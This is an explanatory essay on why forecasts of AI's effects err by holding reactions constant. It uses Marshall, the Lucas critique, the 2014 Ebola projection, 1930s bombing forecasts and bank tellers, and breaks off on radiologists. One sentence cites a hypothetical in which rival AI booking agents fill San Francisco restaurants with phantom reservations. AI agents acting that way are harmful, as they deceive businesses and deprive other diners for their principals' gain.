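# Holding everything else constant in forecasts of AI's effects

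## What it means to hold everything else constant

A forecast can correctly predict what a new technology will do and still be wrong about its effects. Suppose a county's land surveyors carry out 10,000 surveys a year, at ten hours each, and a new drone halves the time a survey takes. A forecaster tests the drone, confirms that it works as promised, and predicts that the surveyors' yearly work will fall from 100,000 hours to 50,000, assuming the number of surveys stays the same. The drone performs as it did in the test, but surveys are now cheaper, so landowners start ordering them for fences and sheds that they used to put up by guesswork. A few years later, the surveyors are working 80,000 hours a year.

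Many forecasts of the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) change one thing and leave everything else as it was. They go straight from what a system can do in a test to the number of jobs lost, attacks launched or votes changed, as if employers, defenders and voters would carry on as before. Economists call this assumption *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things equal". It is a legitimate assumption that becomes a mistake only at a particular step.

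### Marshall's pound

The classic defence of holding everything else constant comes from Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890). He wrote that people have limited powers, so they must break a complex question into pieces and study one at a time. Meanwhile, they shut the inconvenient causes away in "a pound called Caeteris Paribus". *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2008) explains that this is the pound of "impoundment". Later they let the causes out again, a few at a time, and combine the partial answers. Marshall acknowledged that the narrower the question, the more exactly an economist can handle it, but the less it corresponds to real life.

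Marshall's example is the fish market. Suppose a cattle disease makes meat scarce for a year or two, so people want more fish. Over that period an economist can ignore the weather, because its effects cancel out within days, and the number of people who grow up to be seafarers, because it changes too slowly. The price of fish rises, by an amount that depends on how many old boats owners can refit and how many sailors good wages will keep at home to fish. Now suppose instead that people permanently lose their taste for meat. Over a generation, new fishermen learn the trade, and boatbuilders and net-makers organise themselves better as they work on a larger scale. Marshall concluded that, unless the sea runs short of fish, the price ends up lower than it was at the start. Higher demand raises the price in the short run but lowers it in the long run, because factors that could be held constant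 over a year or two have time to change over a generation.

What a forecaster may hold constant therefore depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Alfred Marshall and the Origin of Ceteris Paribus* (2016), Marshall warned that holding broad forces constant for "a whole generation" distorts the facts, since even indirect influences can add up to great effects over that time. He thought the danger was greatest in industries whose costs fall as they grow, where the method is also most tempting, and software fits that description rather well.

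The same article quotes the economist Joseph Persky, who took the Latin phrase as a reminder that the analysis may be leaving something out, a way to "flag our fallibility". The mistake is to drop that reminder. At the present number of surveys, the drone would save the county 50,000 hours, but the test of the drone does not support the prediction that the surveyors will lose 50,000 hours of work.

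### Direct effects, reactions and total effects

The difference between the two statements has a compact form. Let A be the technology (how capable it is, or how widely people use it), Y the outcome of interest, and R₁, R₂ and so on the *reactions*, meaning the things that people, firms, institutions or adversaries change because of the technology. Then

dY/dA = ∂Y/∂A + Σ (∂Y/∂Rᵢ)(dRᵢ/dA)

The total effect equals the direct effect plus the effects of all the reactions. The direct effect, ∂Y/∂A, is the change in the outcome while every reaction stays at zero. For each reaction, dRᵢ/dA is how far it moves when the technology changes, and ∂Y/∂Rᵢ is how much the outcome shifts for each unit of that movement. A forecaster who holds everything else constant is estimating that every dRᵢ/dA is zero, which is often implausible.

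In the surveyors' county, the drone saves five hours on each of 10,000 surveys, so the direct effect is −50,000 hours. The drone is the same in the three cases that follow, but the reaction to it differs. In the first, landowners order 6,000 extra surveys at the new rate of five hours, which adds 30,000 hours. The total is −20,000, so the reaction *dampens* the effect. In the second, the land registry decides that one drone map of a whole village will serve for every plot in it, and the number of surveys falls from 10,000 to 6,000. Those 4,000 fewer surveys, at five hours each, save another 20,000 hours. The total is −70,000, so the reaction *amplifies* the effect. In the third, surveys are so cheap that landowners order 22,000 of them, and the surveyors work 110,000 hours, more than before the drone.

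(Strictly, the formula holds for small changes. For a change as large as a halving, one has to fix the order of the sums, and here the direct effect uses the old number of surveys and the reaction uses the new hours per survey. Reactions also affect one another, so each dRᵢ/dA has to be the movement that remains after they have done so.)

Reactions take time. In the drone's first year, few landowners will have thought of ordering a survey for a shed, and surveyors' work may have fallen to about 50,000 hours. The forecast would then be right about the first year but wrong about the decade. The *adjustment lag*, the time between the direct effect and a reaction large enough to matter, is therefore as important as the size of the reaction. Optimistic forecasts can also go wrong by ignoring the lag, since a surveyor who lost the job in the first year and moved away gets nothing from the orders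 that come in the fourth.

A reaction that works can still cost money. Suppose a gadget that opens cheap door locks appears in a town of 50,000 households with 1,000 burglaries a year, and a forecaster expects burglaries to double. Every household buys a better lock for $100, and burglaries stay at 1,000. Someone who counts only burglaries will conclude that the gadget was harmless, even though the town spent $5 million to keep them from rising.

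These examples include most of the kinds of reaction that matter for technology forecasts. Prices change, and buyers respond. Firms reorganise work around a machine instead of fitting it into the old routine, so surveyors who measure less might spend more of the day settling boundary disputes. Institutions change their rules, as the registry did, and the new rules can increase or reduce the predicted effect. Adversaries are harder to predict, because a burglar looks for the response that harms the householder most, and past averages are a poor guide to someone who is trying to depart from them. Finally, people react to the forecast itself.

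Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the methods of AI research assume everything else stays constant. Developers train systems on fixed data and score them on fixed tests, which do not change in response as the systems improve. In the field's standard mathematics, the probability P(s′|s,a) that an action a turns situation s into situation s′ does not depend on the system's policy π, its general way of acting. Once the system is in use, people, organisations and other algorithms adapt to it, and P becomes P_π, a different set of probabilities for each policy. These changes happen at different speeds, since a developer can update a model in days while skills and laws take weeks to years. The authors also claim that more capable systems provoke sharper adaptation and so undermine themselves faster. This is a reasonable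 conjecture, but nobody has measured the effect, and the support for it is a formal argument and scenarios, including an invented one in which rival booking agents fill San Francisco's restaurants with phantom reservations.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had this argument among themselves fifty years earlier, over policy instead of technology. Governments at the time were comparing policies with large statistical models of the economy. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote such a model as

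yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy in a given period, x the variables that policy sets, ε random shocks, and θ a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, an economist fed two different series of x into the model and left θ alone.

Lucas objected to holding θ fixed. The numbers in θ summarise decisions that households and firms make, and those decisions depend on what people expect to happen. Reasonable expectations depend in turn on the policy in force, so when the policy changes and people understand the change, they decide differently and θ changes too. An economist who keeps the old θ has calculated what the new policy would do to people who still behave as if the old one applied.

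Lucas worked this out for a tax credit on business equipment. Earlier economists had estimated the credit's effect by assuming that firms would regard it as permanent. But a credit meant to fight a recession is temporary, and a firm that expects it to lapse has a strong reason to buy now. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas found that switching on a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the capital firms want by about seven times as much as the permanent-credit method implied. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller with realistic delays in investment. Holding expectations constant made the forecast several times too small, although people tend to associate this mistake with exaggeration.

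Lucas's other well-known case is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his simplified version, output rises above its trend in proportion to actual inflation minus expected inflation, because sellers who see their own price go up cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising. As long as average inflation is stable, the data show a steady trade-off, and a government might conclude that it can raise output by raising inflation. But if it raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect the higher rate, the gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and output returns to trend.

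Lucas did not think that this ruined forecasting in general. Forecasters who look a few quarters ahead keep re-estimating θ, and their forecasts can be good, although a tax that the government announces as temporary can shift behaviour immediately. How quickly θ moves is an empirical question. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed its policy sharply to bring inflation down. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard looked for the shifts that the critique implies. He found substantial evidence of one in the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates, but little sign of a direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982. Bond traders had reacted, but the people who set wages and prices apparently had not, or not much. Marcellino and Salmon noted that some economists accept the critique almost without question while many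 others simply ignore it, and Blanchard's mixed result supports neither approach.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In Lucas's argument people respond to a policy, but they can also respond to a prediction. The sociologist Robert K. Merton pointed out in 1936 that a public prediction about society becomes a new element in the situation it describes. His example was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate while workers grew poorer. The forecast helped to persuade workers to organise, and organised workers could resist what Marx had predicted. A forecast is self-defeating if it prompts action that makes it false. Computer scientists now study the wider class of forecasts that affect what they predict, which they call *performative prediction*. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that changes who turns out to vote.

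This can leave a forecaster with no correct number to publish. Suppose a health officer knows that an outbreak will reach 1,000 cases if people carry on as usual and 300 if they stay at home, and that people will stay at home only if the forecast is above 500. If the officer publishes 1,000, the result is 300. If the officer publishes 300, the result is 1,000. What the officer can truthfully publish is a *conditional forecast*: 1,000 cases if people carry on, 300 if they stay at home. Both halves remain true whatever people do next. (Conditional questions are one of the two main remedies for the held-constant mistake, the other being general-equilibrium models, which work out the responses of many markets together.)

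Readers drop the condition from conditional forecasts, and the result then looks like any other miss. In the surveying example, hours fell to 80,000 when the forecast was 50,000. The drone may have halved the hours per survey while landowners ordered more surveys, in which case the forecaster was wrong to hold demand constant. Or landowners may have ordered no more surveys than before, and the drone, outside the test field, cut a survey only from ten hours to eight, in which case the forecaster was wrong about the drone. Or the forecaster may have written "if the number of surveys stays at 10,000" and a newspaper cut the clause, in which case the error is the newspaper's. The total is the same in each case, so finding the error requires checking how the drone performed, what else changed, and what the forecaster actually wrote.

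### The 2014 Ebola projection

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa provides a real case of the lost condition. In September 2014, when cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone were doubling about every 20 days, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014). The paper used a spreadsheet model that sorted patients by whether they were in treatment units, at home or in the community with some protection against spreading the disease, or at home with no effective isolation. It projected that if the trend continued, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after multiplying by 2.5 to account for unreported cases.

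The same sentence included the condition "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior", and CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) repeated it for general readers. Meltzer and colleagues also used the model to find that if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise safely isolated by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. They called the higher projections "very unlikely" once the measures that governments had just promised were in place. Sheridan's (2014) news report, *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, gave the number in its headline without the condition and described it in the opening line as a worst-case scenario. A worst case is the worst of the outcomes that might happen, but this figure was a calculation of what would happen if nobody did anything more, when several governments had already said they would.

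CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016) lists 10,678 cases in Liberia and 14,124 in Sierra Leone by April 2016, a total of 24,802. The often-quoted total of 28,616 includes Guinea, which the projection left out. The uncorrected projection of 550,000 cases was about 22 times the reported count. The projection of 1.4 million was corrected for underreporting, so it should be compared with a corrected count. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) gives the lower correction factors that the agency adopted in January 2015, 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone. Applying them to the final counts gives very roughly 44,000 cases, and 1.4 million is about 32 times that.

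The difference between the projected and actual case counts, half a million, measures the cases the response prevented only if the projection was accurate for a world without the response. There are good reasons to doubt that it was. From the last data in late August to 20 January is about seven doublings, so small errors become very large. If the true doubling time had been 25 days instead of 20, the same arithmetic would give little more than a third as many cases. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that it might be better to stop at about three months, and their projection ran for nearly five. The growth may not have been exponential either, since many epidemics grow more slowly than that from early on. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) discuss this in their review of the forecasts, *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. In November 2014, Chowell,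 Simonsen and colleagues (2014) had already reported in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* that different models produced different results for Liberia. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) showed in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* that some common ways of fitting such models produce large errors together with unwarranted confidence. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the projection misestimated the disease.

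Another part would have appeared without foreign help, because people who watch their neighbours die change how they nurse the sick and bury the dead. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* describes how new treatment centres opened there at the same time as efforts to involve communities and make funerals safer, so the separate contributions are hard to tell apart.

The projection probably helped prevent the outcome it projected. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of CDC's role in the epidemic, credits the model's worst-case scenarios with having "helped stimulate a massive global response". But that is an agency's view of its own work, and some of the commitments came before the projection was published. USAID (2016), the American aid agency, put US government funding for the response at about $2.59 billion, and WHO (2016) still counted 11,310 deaths in the three countries.

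To find out what the response achieved, researchers had to make a narrower comparison. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* covers Liberia from 23 September to 31 October 2014. It starts from a version of the CDC model fitted to what had actually happened, with 20% of patients in treatment units, 35% in community care or similar settings, and 45% at home without effective isolation. The researchers moved the 20% into the group without isolation, left everything else unchanged, and recalculated the number of cases. They did the same with the 35%. This comparison also holds everything else constant, and it still depends on the model's estimates of how the disease spreads. But it covers less than six weeks, all of them in the past, and it estimates the effect of one part of the response at a time.

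## The 1930s forecasts of death from bombing

Before the Second World War, British officials forecast how many civilians would die if Germany bombed the country. Like the Ebola projection, the forecast helped prompt the response that followed. But officials later estimated both the weight of the bombs and the harm each ton did, so the error is easier to locate than in the Ebola case.

The best-known version of the forecast includes no number. On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving as a senior minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) notes that the debate was about disarmament. In the extract on Speakola (1932), a website of speeches, Baldwin gives as his reason the vast area of sky around any large town.

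Baldwin had good grounds for the claim in 1932. Basil Collier's *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the official history *The Defence of the United Kingdom* (1957), explains that bombers had doubled in speed since 1918. Fighters now had to take off while the raiders were still out at sea, where nobody could detect them. Engineers had tried huge concrete "acoustic mirrors", with disappointing results. Radar solved the problem a few years later, but it was secret, so people who had heard the forecast could not know about the reaction to it. When an MP asked Baldwin in 1936 whether better defences had made his statement untrue, he replied, according to Hansard's *Air Defence*, that there had been valuable progress and that it would not be in the public interest to describe it.

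### The planners' arithmetic

Officials who had to order hospital beds needed a number. Richard Titmuss traced how they got one in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), part of the official history of the war. The calculation was

deaths = tons per day × days × casualties per ton × share of casualties who die

The Air Staff supplied the estimates of bomb tonnage and kept raising them. *The Expected Attack*, the book's first chapter, gives the 1924 estimate as 100 tons on London on the first day, 75 on the second and 50 a day after that. The estimate for Britain rose to 150 tons a day in 1934 and 644 in 1937. By 1939 planners expected an average of 700 tons a day for the first fortnight, and perhaps 3,500 tons on London in the first 24 hours.

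The other numbers hardly moved. From 1924 the Air Staff assumed 50 casualties per ton in a dense city, a third of them fatal. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning, assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. That is what the formula gives for 600 tons a day:

600 × 60 × 50 × ⅓ = 600,000

The figure of 50 casualties per ton came from sixteen night raids on London in 1917–18, in which 21 tons of bombs caused 1,088 casualties. Titmuss challenged it in a long footnote to his second chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. The official air history put the tonnage at about 24.5. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter had caused another 28. Over 40% of the total came from two raids. Excluding the casualties from the shells and the rush, and using the higher tonnage,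 leaves about 38 per ton. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come from.

In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department raised the multiplier to 72 casualties per ton of bombs, because 42 tons had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March. About six months later, before the Second World War began, the Home Office received figures for Barcelona covering almost the whole Spanish war. They showed 17.2 casualties per ton from 730 tons of bombs, which was very close to the rate British cities would experience. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the planners ever saw these figures.

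### Where the error lay

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest attack | 3,500 tons in 24 hours | about 1,200 tons in one night |
| Average weight on London | 700 tons a day | about 200 tons a night, autumn 1940 |
| Casualties per ton, large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Deaths per ton, large cities | 17 to 24 | 4 to 5 |
| Civilian deaths | 600,000 in sixty days | 60,595 in the whole war |

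The death toll comes from Titmuss's appendix *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* and includes Northern Ireland. Collier's appendix *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing* attributes 51,509 of the deaths to ordinary bombing and nearly all the rest to flying bombs and rockets. The forecast for two months was about ten times the actual toll over nearly six years.

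The forecasts were wrong partly because they overestimated German capacity. An air minister told Parliament after the war that the German air force, the Luftwaffe, dropped at most 1,200 tons on Britain in one night (Hansard, 1948). According to German records in Collier's chapter *The Night Offensive Against London*, the Luftwaffe aimed about 13,600 tons of high explosive at London by night between 7 September and mid-November 1940, an average of about 200 tons a night. The forecast rate was three and a half times that average. It was too high even though the forecasters had assumed that the bombers would fly from Germany, and Germany had since captured closer airfields in France and the Low Countries.

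The multiplier was the larger error. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss gives an estimate of 8,200 tons for the bombs that fell on the London region up to December 1941. A planner who had known that figure in advance would have predicted about 137,000 deaths. The recorded number for 1940 and 1941 is 20,083, so with the tonnage exactly right the forecast would still have been nearly seven times too high. (The tonnage is itself uncertain. In *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, Titmuss found that German claims for seven heavy raids were 2.7 times the British estimates. If the Germans were right, each ton killed even fewer people.)

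The London region includes thinly populated suburbs, so it is fairer to compare the multiplier with the 15 to 20 casualties per ton that Titmuss found for night raids on large cities. Correcting the 1917–18 data lowers the multiplier from 50 to 38, which is still about twice the observed figure. The remaining difference combines the effects of chance in a sample of sixteen raids, changes in bombs and buildings, and every reaction that moved people away from the explosions or protected them.

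Historians can estimate the effects of a few of these reactions. In early 1941 a ton of bombs caused about 20 casualties in parts of London with more than 40 people to the acre, and 2.9 where there were fewer than five, so moving people even a few miles out helped a great deal. Day raids caused roughly 50% more casualties per ton than night raids, but the German switch to night bombing explains little of the gap between forecast and actual casualties, because the original multiplier already came from night raids. In Belfast, casualties in the second big raid of 1941 were about a quarter of those in the first. Collier's *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications* attributes the fall to people leaving the city or taking shelter as soon as the sirens sounded, though one pair of raids is weak evidence. Nobody has a reliable breakdown of the effects of shelters, evacuation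 and the blackout across the whole country. Titmuss listed government protection, poor research and exaggerated fear among the reasons casualties were lower than forecast, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

The planners did not hold everything constant. In 1937 the Air Staff calculated that German bombers could carry 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for aircraft sent against France, then made further deductions for British fighters, guns, counter-attacks and bad weather, which left 644 tons. But the multiplier did not allow for people leaving the city, and Titmuss pointed out that a city bombed that heavily would have begun to empty within days.

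A forecast can also get the total right by accident. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood predicted the damage and casualties that 500 bombers would cause in Coventry, and a government book later stated that the November raid had confirmed their predictions exactly. Titmuss noted that the raid involved 330 bombers, by his count, and half the bombs Bernal and Garwood had assumed. If the totals did match, each bomb did about twice the predicted harm.

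### How the forecast changed policy

The Ministry of Health calculated it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms. The Home Office considered mass graves and lime, since coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month. The police wanted 17,000 soldiers to control people fleeing London. Eminent psychiatrists warned that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the official figures meant 3 to 4 million cases in six months. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the ministry that he had seen no marked increase in acute mental illness in that city.

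The expected panic did not happen. The Spectator (1950), reviewing Titmuss's book, reported that officials had to persuade people to leave the cities, that only 45% of the expected number left in the first official evacuation, and that psychiatrists had empty consulting rooms once the bombing began.

Evacuation and shelters certainly saved lives, so the forecast was partly self-defeating. Acting on it also did harm. Between 1939 and 1941, falls killed over 2,300 more people aged over 65 than peacetime rates would imply. Accidental deaths in that age group began to rise in 1939, before the heavy raids, which suggested to Titmuss that the blackout was responsible. Officials had also prepared for many deaths but made little provision for the homeless. Bombs drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian killed, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, at least temporarily.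 Per ton of bombs, the planners had overestimated deaths and underestimated damage to houses.

The effect on foreign policy is harder to measure. Winston Churchill wrote afterwards that any minister who thought of standing up to Hitler had to picture London in ruins and its people slaughtered. That fear was one reason for appeasement, along with the memory of the First World War, the cost of rearmament and the weakness of the army. The Luftwaffe was unprepared for a major war in the autumn of 1938, when Britain agreed at Munich to the dismemberment of Czechoslovakia, and this contributed to Hitler's decision to negotiate. The trenches and gas masks that appeared in London during the crisis encouraged at least one senior German air commander to consider terror bombing as a way to pressure Britain.

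Fear of the bomber also affected how Britain rearmed. In 1934 official advisers asked for an army that could help hold the Low Countries, partly because fighters and observation posts there would make London easier to defend. Ministers cut the army's share of the proposed spending by about half and relied largely on a bigger air force to deter Germany. A stronger army might not have saved the Low Countries in 1940, but the government had saved money on one of the few measures that could have kept the bombers at a distance.

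### Attackers adapt too

Both attackers and defenders kept changing their methods during the air war. It therefore does not support discounting frightening forecasts on the assumption that defenders will catch up in time.

Britain's air defences did well by day. On 9 September 1940 Germany sent more than 200 bombers against London, and Collier's appendix *The Battle of Britain* records that only about 90 got near their objectives. David Jordan, a historian of air power, argues that Britain had worked on air defence throughout the interwar years and had the most effective system in the world by 1939.

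The Luftwaffe responded by moving most of its bombing to the night, when fighters could rarely find a target. German crews followed radio beams to find theirs. Williamson Murray, in *German and British Adaptations and the Context of German Strategic Decision Making*, describes how R. V. Jones, a 28-year-old physicist, persuaded Churchill in June 1940 to order a search for the beams, against the advice of most senior scientists and air officers. An aircraft found one that evening, and a month later the British had jamming measures under way. Specialist German crews also used a more precise beam system to start marker fires for the other crews. The British lit decoy fires, and in March 1941 sixteen out of seventeen drew at least some bombs away from their targets. British night fighters carried radar, and with new ground stations to guide them they made 95 radar contacts that month, up from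 44 in January.

Yet most of the bombers got through. On the night of 14 November 1940, 449 of the 509 sent to Coventry reached it. In all of December, British guns and fighters claimed only fourteen aircraft. Collier judged the night battle "at best" a draw. Civilian deaths in Britain fell from about 20,000 in 1941 to 3,200 in 1942, mainly because Hitler had sent the bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. Anyone who credited the defences with the whole fall would have made a new forecasting error. Baldwin had later put his claim in a more useful form. *It’s that quote again — II* (2019), on the history blog Airminded, quotes him as saying that some bombers would always get through, but that a strong defence might make the attacker wonder whether "the game was worth the candle".

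The attackers often stayed ahead of the defenders over Germany and Japan. In July 1943 British bombers approaching Hamburg dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes, and the raids killed between 35,000 and 40,000 people. Germany changed its night-fighter tactics, and in March 1944 the British lost 95 bombers in a single raid on Nuremberg. By the time of the Dresden raids in February 1945, which killed about 25,000 people, Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots and could barely respond. The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 civilians across Europe during the war, about the number that the British committee had expected in Britain alone in sixty days.

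No fixed number of deaths per ton could have fit every raid. According to Hansard, on the heaviest night of the British campaign 5,500 tons fell on Germany, mostly on Duisburg, and killed about 2,400 people, or about 0.4 per ton. American bombers had usually attacked Tokyo from high altitude by day, but in March 1945 they attacked from low altitude at night with incendiaries. Roughly 1,700 tons killed at least 80,000 people, or nearly 50 per ton. The British planners' most pessimistic figure, 24 deaths per ton, was about five times the actual rate in London and half the rate in Tokyo.

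## Bank tellers and radiologists, two jobs expected to disappear

The number of bank tellers in a country, like the air-raid planners' death toll, is a product of simpler numbers, in this case branches and tellers per branch. A cash machine directly affects only the number of tellers per branch, but when American banks began installing automated teller machines (ATMs) in the 1970s, many people expected tellers to disappear. *ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers, But Today's Tech Will*, a blog post by the financial software company MX, cites a 1973 New York Times article for the expectation that machines would replace "up to 75 percent" of tellers. When Chase Manhattan opened a branch without tellers in Grand Central Terminal, a New York Daily News writer thought the teller seemed "a vestige of a past era".

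ATMs worked as their makers promised, yet teller jobs lasted for decades. Economists have since retold the story as a warning against predicting mass unemployment. The warning is a good one, but a step is missing from the arithmetic in the version they tell, and after about 2010 that version was a poor guide to what happened to tellers.

### Fewer tellers in more branches

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, gives the standard account. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also began to handle less cash and spend more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, to whom they could sell more profitable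 services.

People often tell this story as if the new branches made up for all the lost positions. They fell a little short:

13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93

For every 100 urban tellers in 1988, there would have been 65 in 2004 if the number of branches had stayed the same. Because banks opened more branches, there were about 93. The new branches therefore offset about 28 of the 35 losses, most but not all of them.

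Nationally, however, the number of tellers rose from 497,000 in 1984 to 545,000 in 1995, according to government figures, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* gives 552,860. Urban branches can't account for the rise, and growth outside the cities is an implausible explanation. If four in five tellers worked in urban areas, the number elsewhere would have had to grow by about half just to raise the national total by 5%.

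The use of averages may be part of the answer. Bessen's 20 and 13 are figures for a branch in the average market, and multiplying them by the growth in all urban branches gives the right total only if large and small markets changed in much the same way. The totals also count jobs rather than hours, so a bank that replaces one full-time teller with two half-time tellers doubles its count without adding any hours of work.

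Counts of bank tellers also differ between sources. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) notes that Bessen had to gather his data from scattered sources. American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage* reports a bankers' association figure of 443,000 tellers at the end of 1995, 12% fewer than a decade earlier. That is about 100,000 below the government's number for the same year, and the trend is in the opposite direction. With data this rough, it is safer to say that teller employment held up while ATMs spread than that ATMs increased it.

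### Who opened the branches?

Cheaper staffing was only one reason to open a branch. U.S. law had long restricted where banks could open branches and how much interest they could pay. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, dates the industry's transformation to 1980, when Congress began to phase out the ceilings on interest rates. Banks could then compete for depositors by offering higher rates, so they looked for ways to cut costs and attract customers, and ATMs helped with both. Many states also relaxed their limits on branches during these decades, and a 1994 federal law opened the way to branches across state lines.

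A bank that had been waiting for permission to open in the next county might have done so even if every branch still needed 20 tellers. So some of the 28 jobs in every hundred that new branches saved were due to lawmakers loosening the rules, and we can't tell how many from Bessen's figures. The fall from 20 to 13 tellers per branch may also have had several causes, since computers were changing how banks handled cheques too. Morisi, writing halfway through the period, described an industry managing growing assets with fewer workers, and thought that bank failures, mergers and perhaps ATMs had reduced employment.

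Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, had already found the mistake of holding everything else constant in forecasts of office work. They reviewed several studies, including one of clerical jobs in banking and insurance, whose forecasters expected computers to cut employment sharply. The forecasters had based demand growth on past trends or official projections, then added a revolution in office technology. Hunt and Hunt objected that such a revolution would make services cheaper and perhaps create new ones, so demand could not be expected to grow as it had before.

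They also thought the forecasters had overrated the machines, and found little solid evidence of large productivity gains. The United States gained about 4 million clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982, and roughly 3 million of them came from the growth of the whole economy. In finance, employers did use fewer clerical workers relative to other staff, but growth outweighed that effect by more than six to one. Most of this growth had nothing to do with office machines, so a forecaster who leaves it out has still held too much constant, but has missed an ordinary trend rather than a reaction to the technology.

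### The phone and the branch

Forecasts of teller employment by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) erred in both directions. *Occupations losing the largest number of jobs, projected 1998-2008* predicted a fall, and *Employment decline in selected occupations, projected 2000-10* predicted a larger one. The 2012 edition of *Tellers*, a guide to the occupation, predicted slight growth instead.

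| Period | Official forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2008 | 31,000 fewer tellers | 607,960 in May 2007, up from 552,860 in May 2004 |
| 2000–10 | 59,000 fewer | 560,000 in 2010 |
| 2010–20 | 7,300 more, to 567,300 | 423,570 in May 2020 |

The 2007 count comes from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, and the 2020 count comes from the same Bureau of Labor Statistics series. The last forecast was about 144,000 tellers too high. The pandemic explains little of this error, because each year's estimate combines three years of surveys.

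The forecasters of 2012 were wrong even though they expected online and mobile banking to bring fewer customers to the teller window. They thought banks would open branches more slowly because some areas already had plenty, but the number of branches soon began to shrink. By 2025 there were 339,200 tellers, according to the current edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, which projects a further 13% fall by 2035. It attributes the decline to branches closing as customers deposit cheques by phone, and to machines that let each branch operate with fewer staff.

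In a March 2026 essay, David Oks called the survival of the tellers "a minor parable of the economics profession", told by economists as eminent as Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and argued that mobile banking had since removed the need for branches. ATMs had made branches cheaper to run, which gave banks a reason to open more of them, but cheaper branches are no use to a bank if customers do all their banking on their phones. In the reassuring version of the story, the number of branches could change, but customers' need to visit them was held constant.

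The official figures support Oks on the size of the fall, which was 44% between 2007 and 2025. They give less support to the claim that there are now far fewer tellers than when ATMs began. Lewis (2026), in *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, puts the number in 1970 at just under 300,000, which is below today's. The American workforce has roughly doubled since then, so tellers are now a much smaller share of it. Phones cannot have caused the whole decline, because nearly a fifth of it had happened by 2010, when few customers had ever deposited a cheque by photographing it. The banking crisis is a more likely cause for those years.

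The other half of Bessen's explanation, that automation makes the remaining work more valuable, did hold up. The median teller earned 71% of the national median wage in 2010 and 84% in 2025. Other factors, such as higher minimum wages, could have raised teller pay, but the figures are consistent with fewer tellers doing more demanding work.

People kept citing bank tellers as a job that had survived automation for years after teller jobs began to decline. In 2017 Marketplace's *Happy birthday, ATMs* reported that mobile banking and newer machines had eliminated more than 100,000 teller jobs in a decade. Two years later a Brookings opinion piece, *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, said that tellers and branches had survived both the ATM and the phone. It cited the fact that there were slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, but comparing those two years doesn't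 show whether the number was rising or falling by 2017. In August 2026 the chief economist of Vanguard, an investment company, was still using tellers to introduce an argument about AI, in Schickling (2026), *Vanguard Chief Economist*, which describes AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase". If that comparison is right, job losses could follow, as they did for tellers.

### "People should stop training radiologists now"

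Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the use of large neural networks trained on examples, would outperform radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

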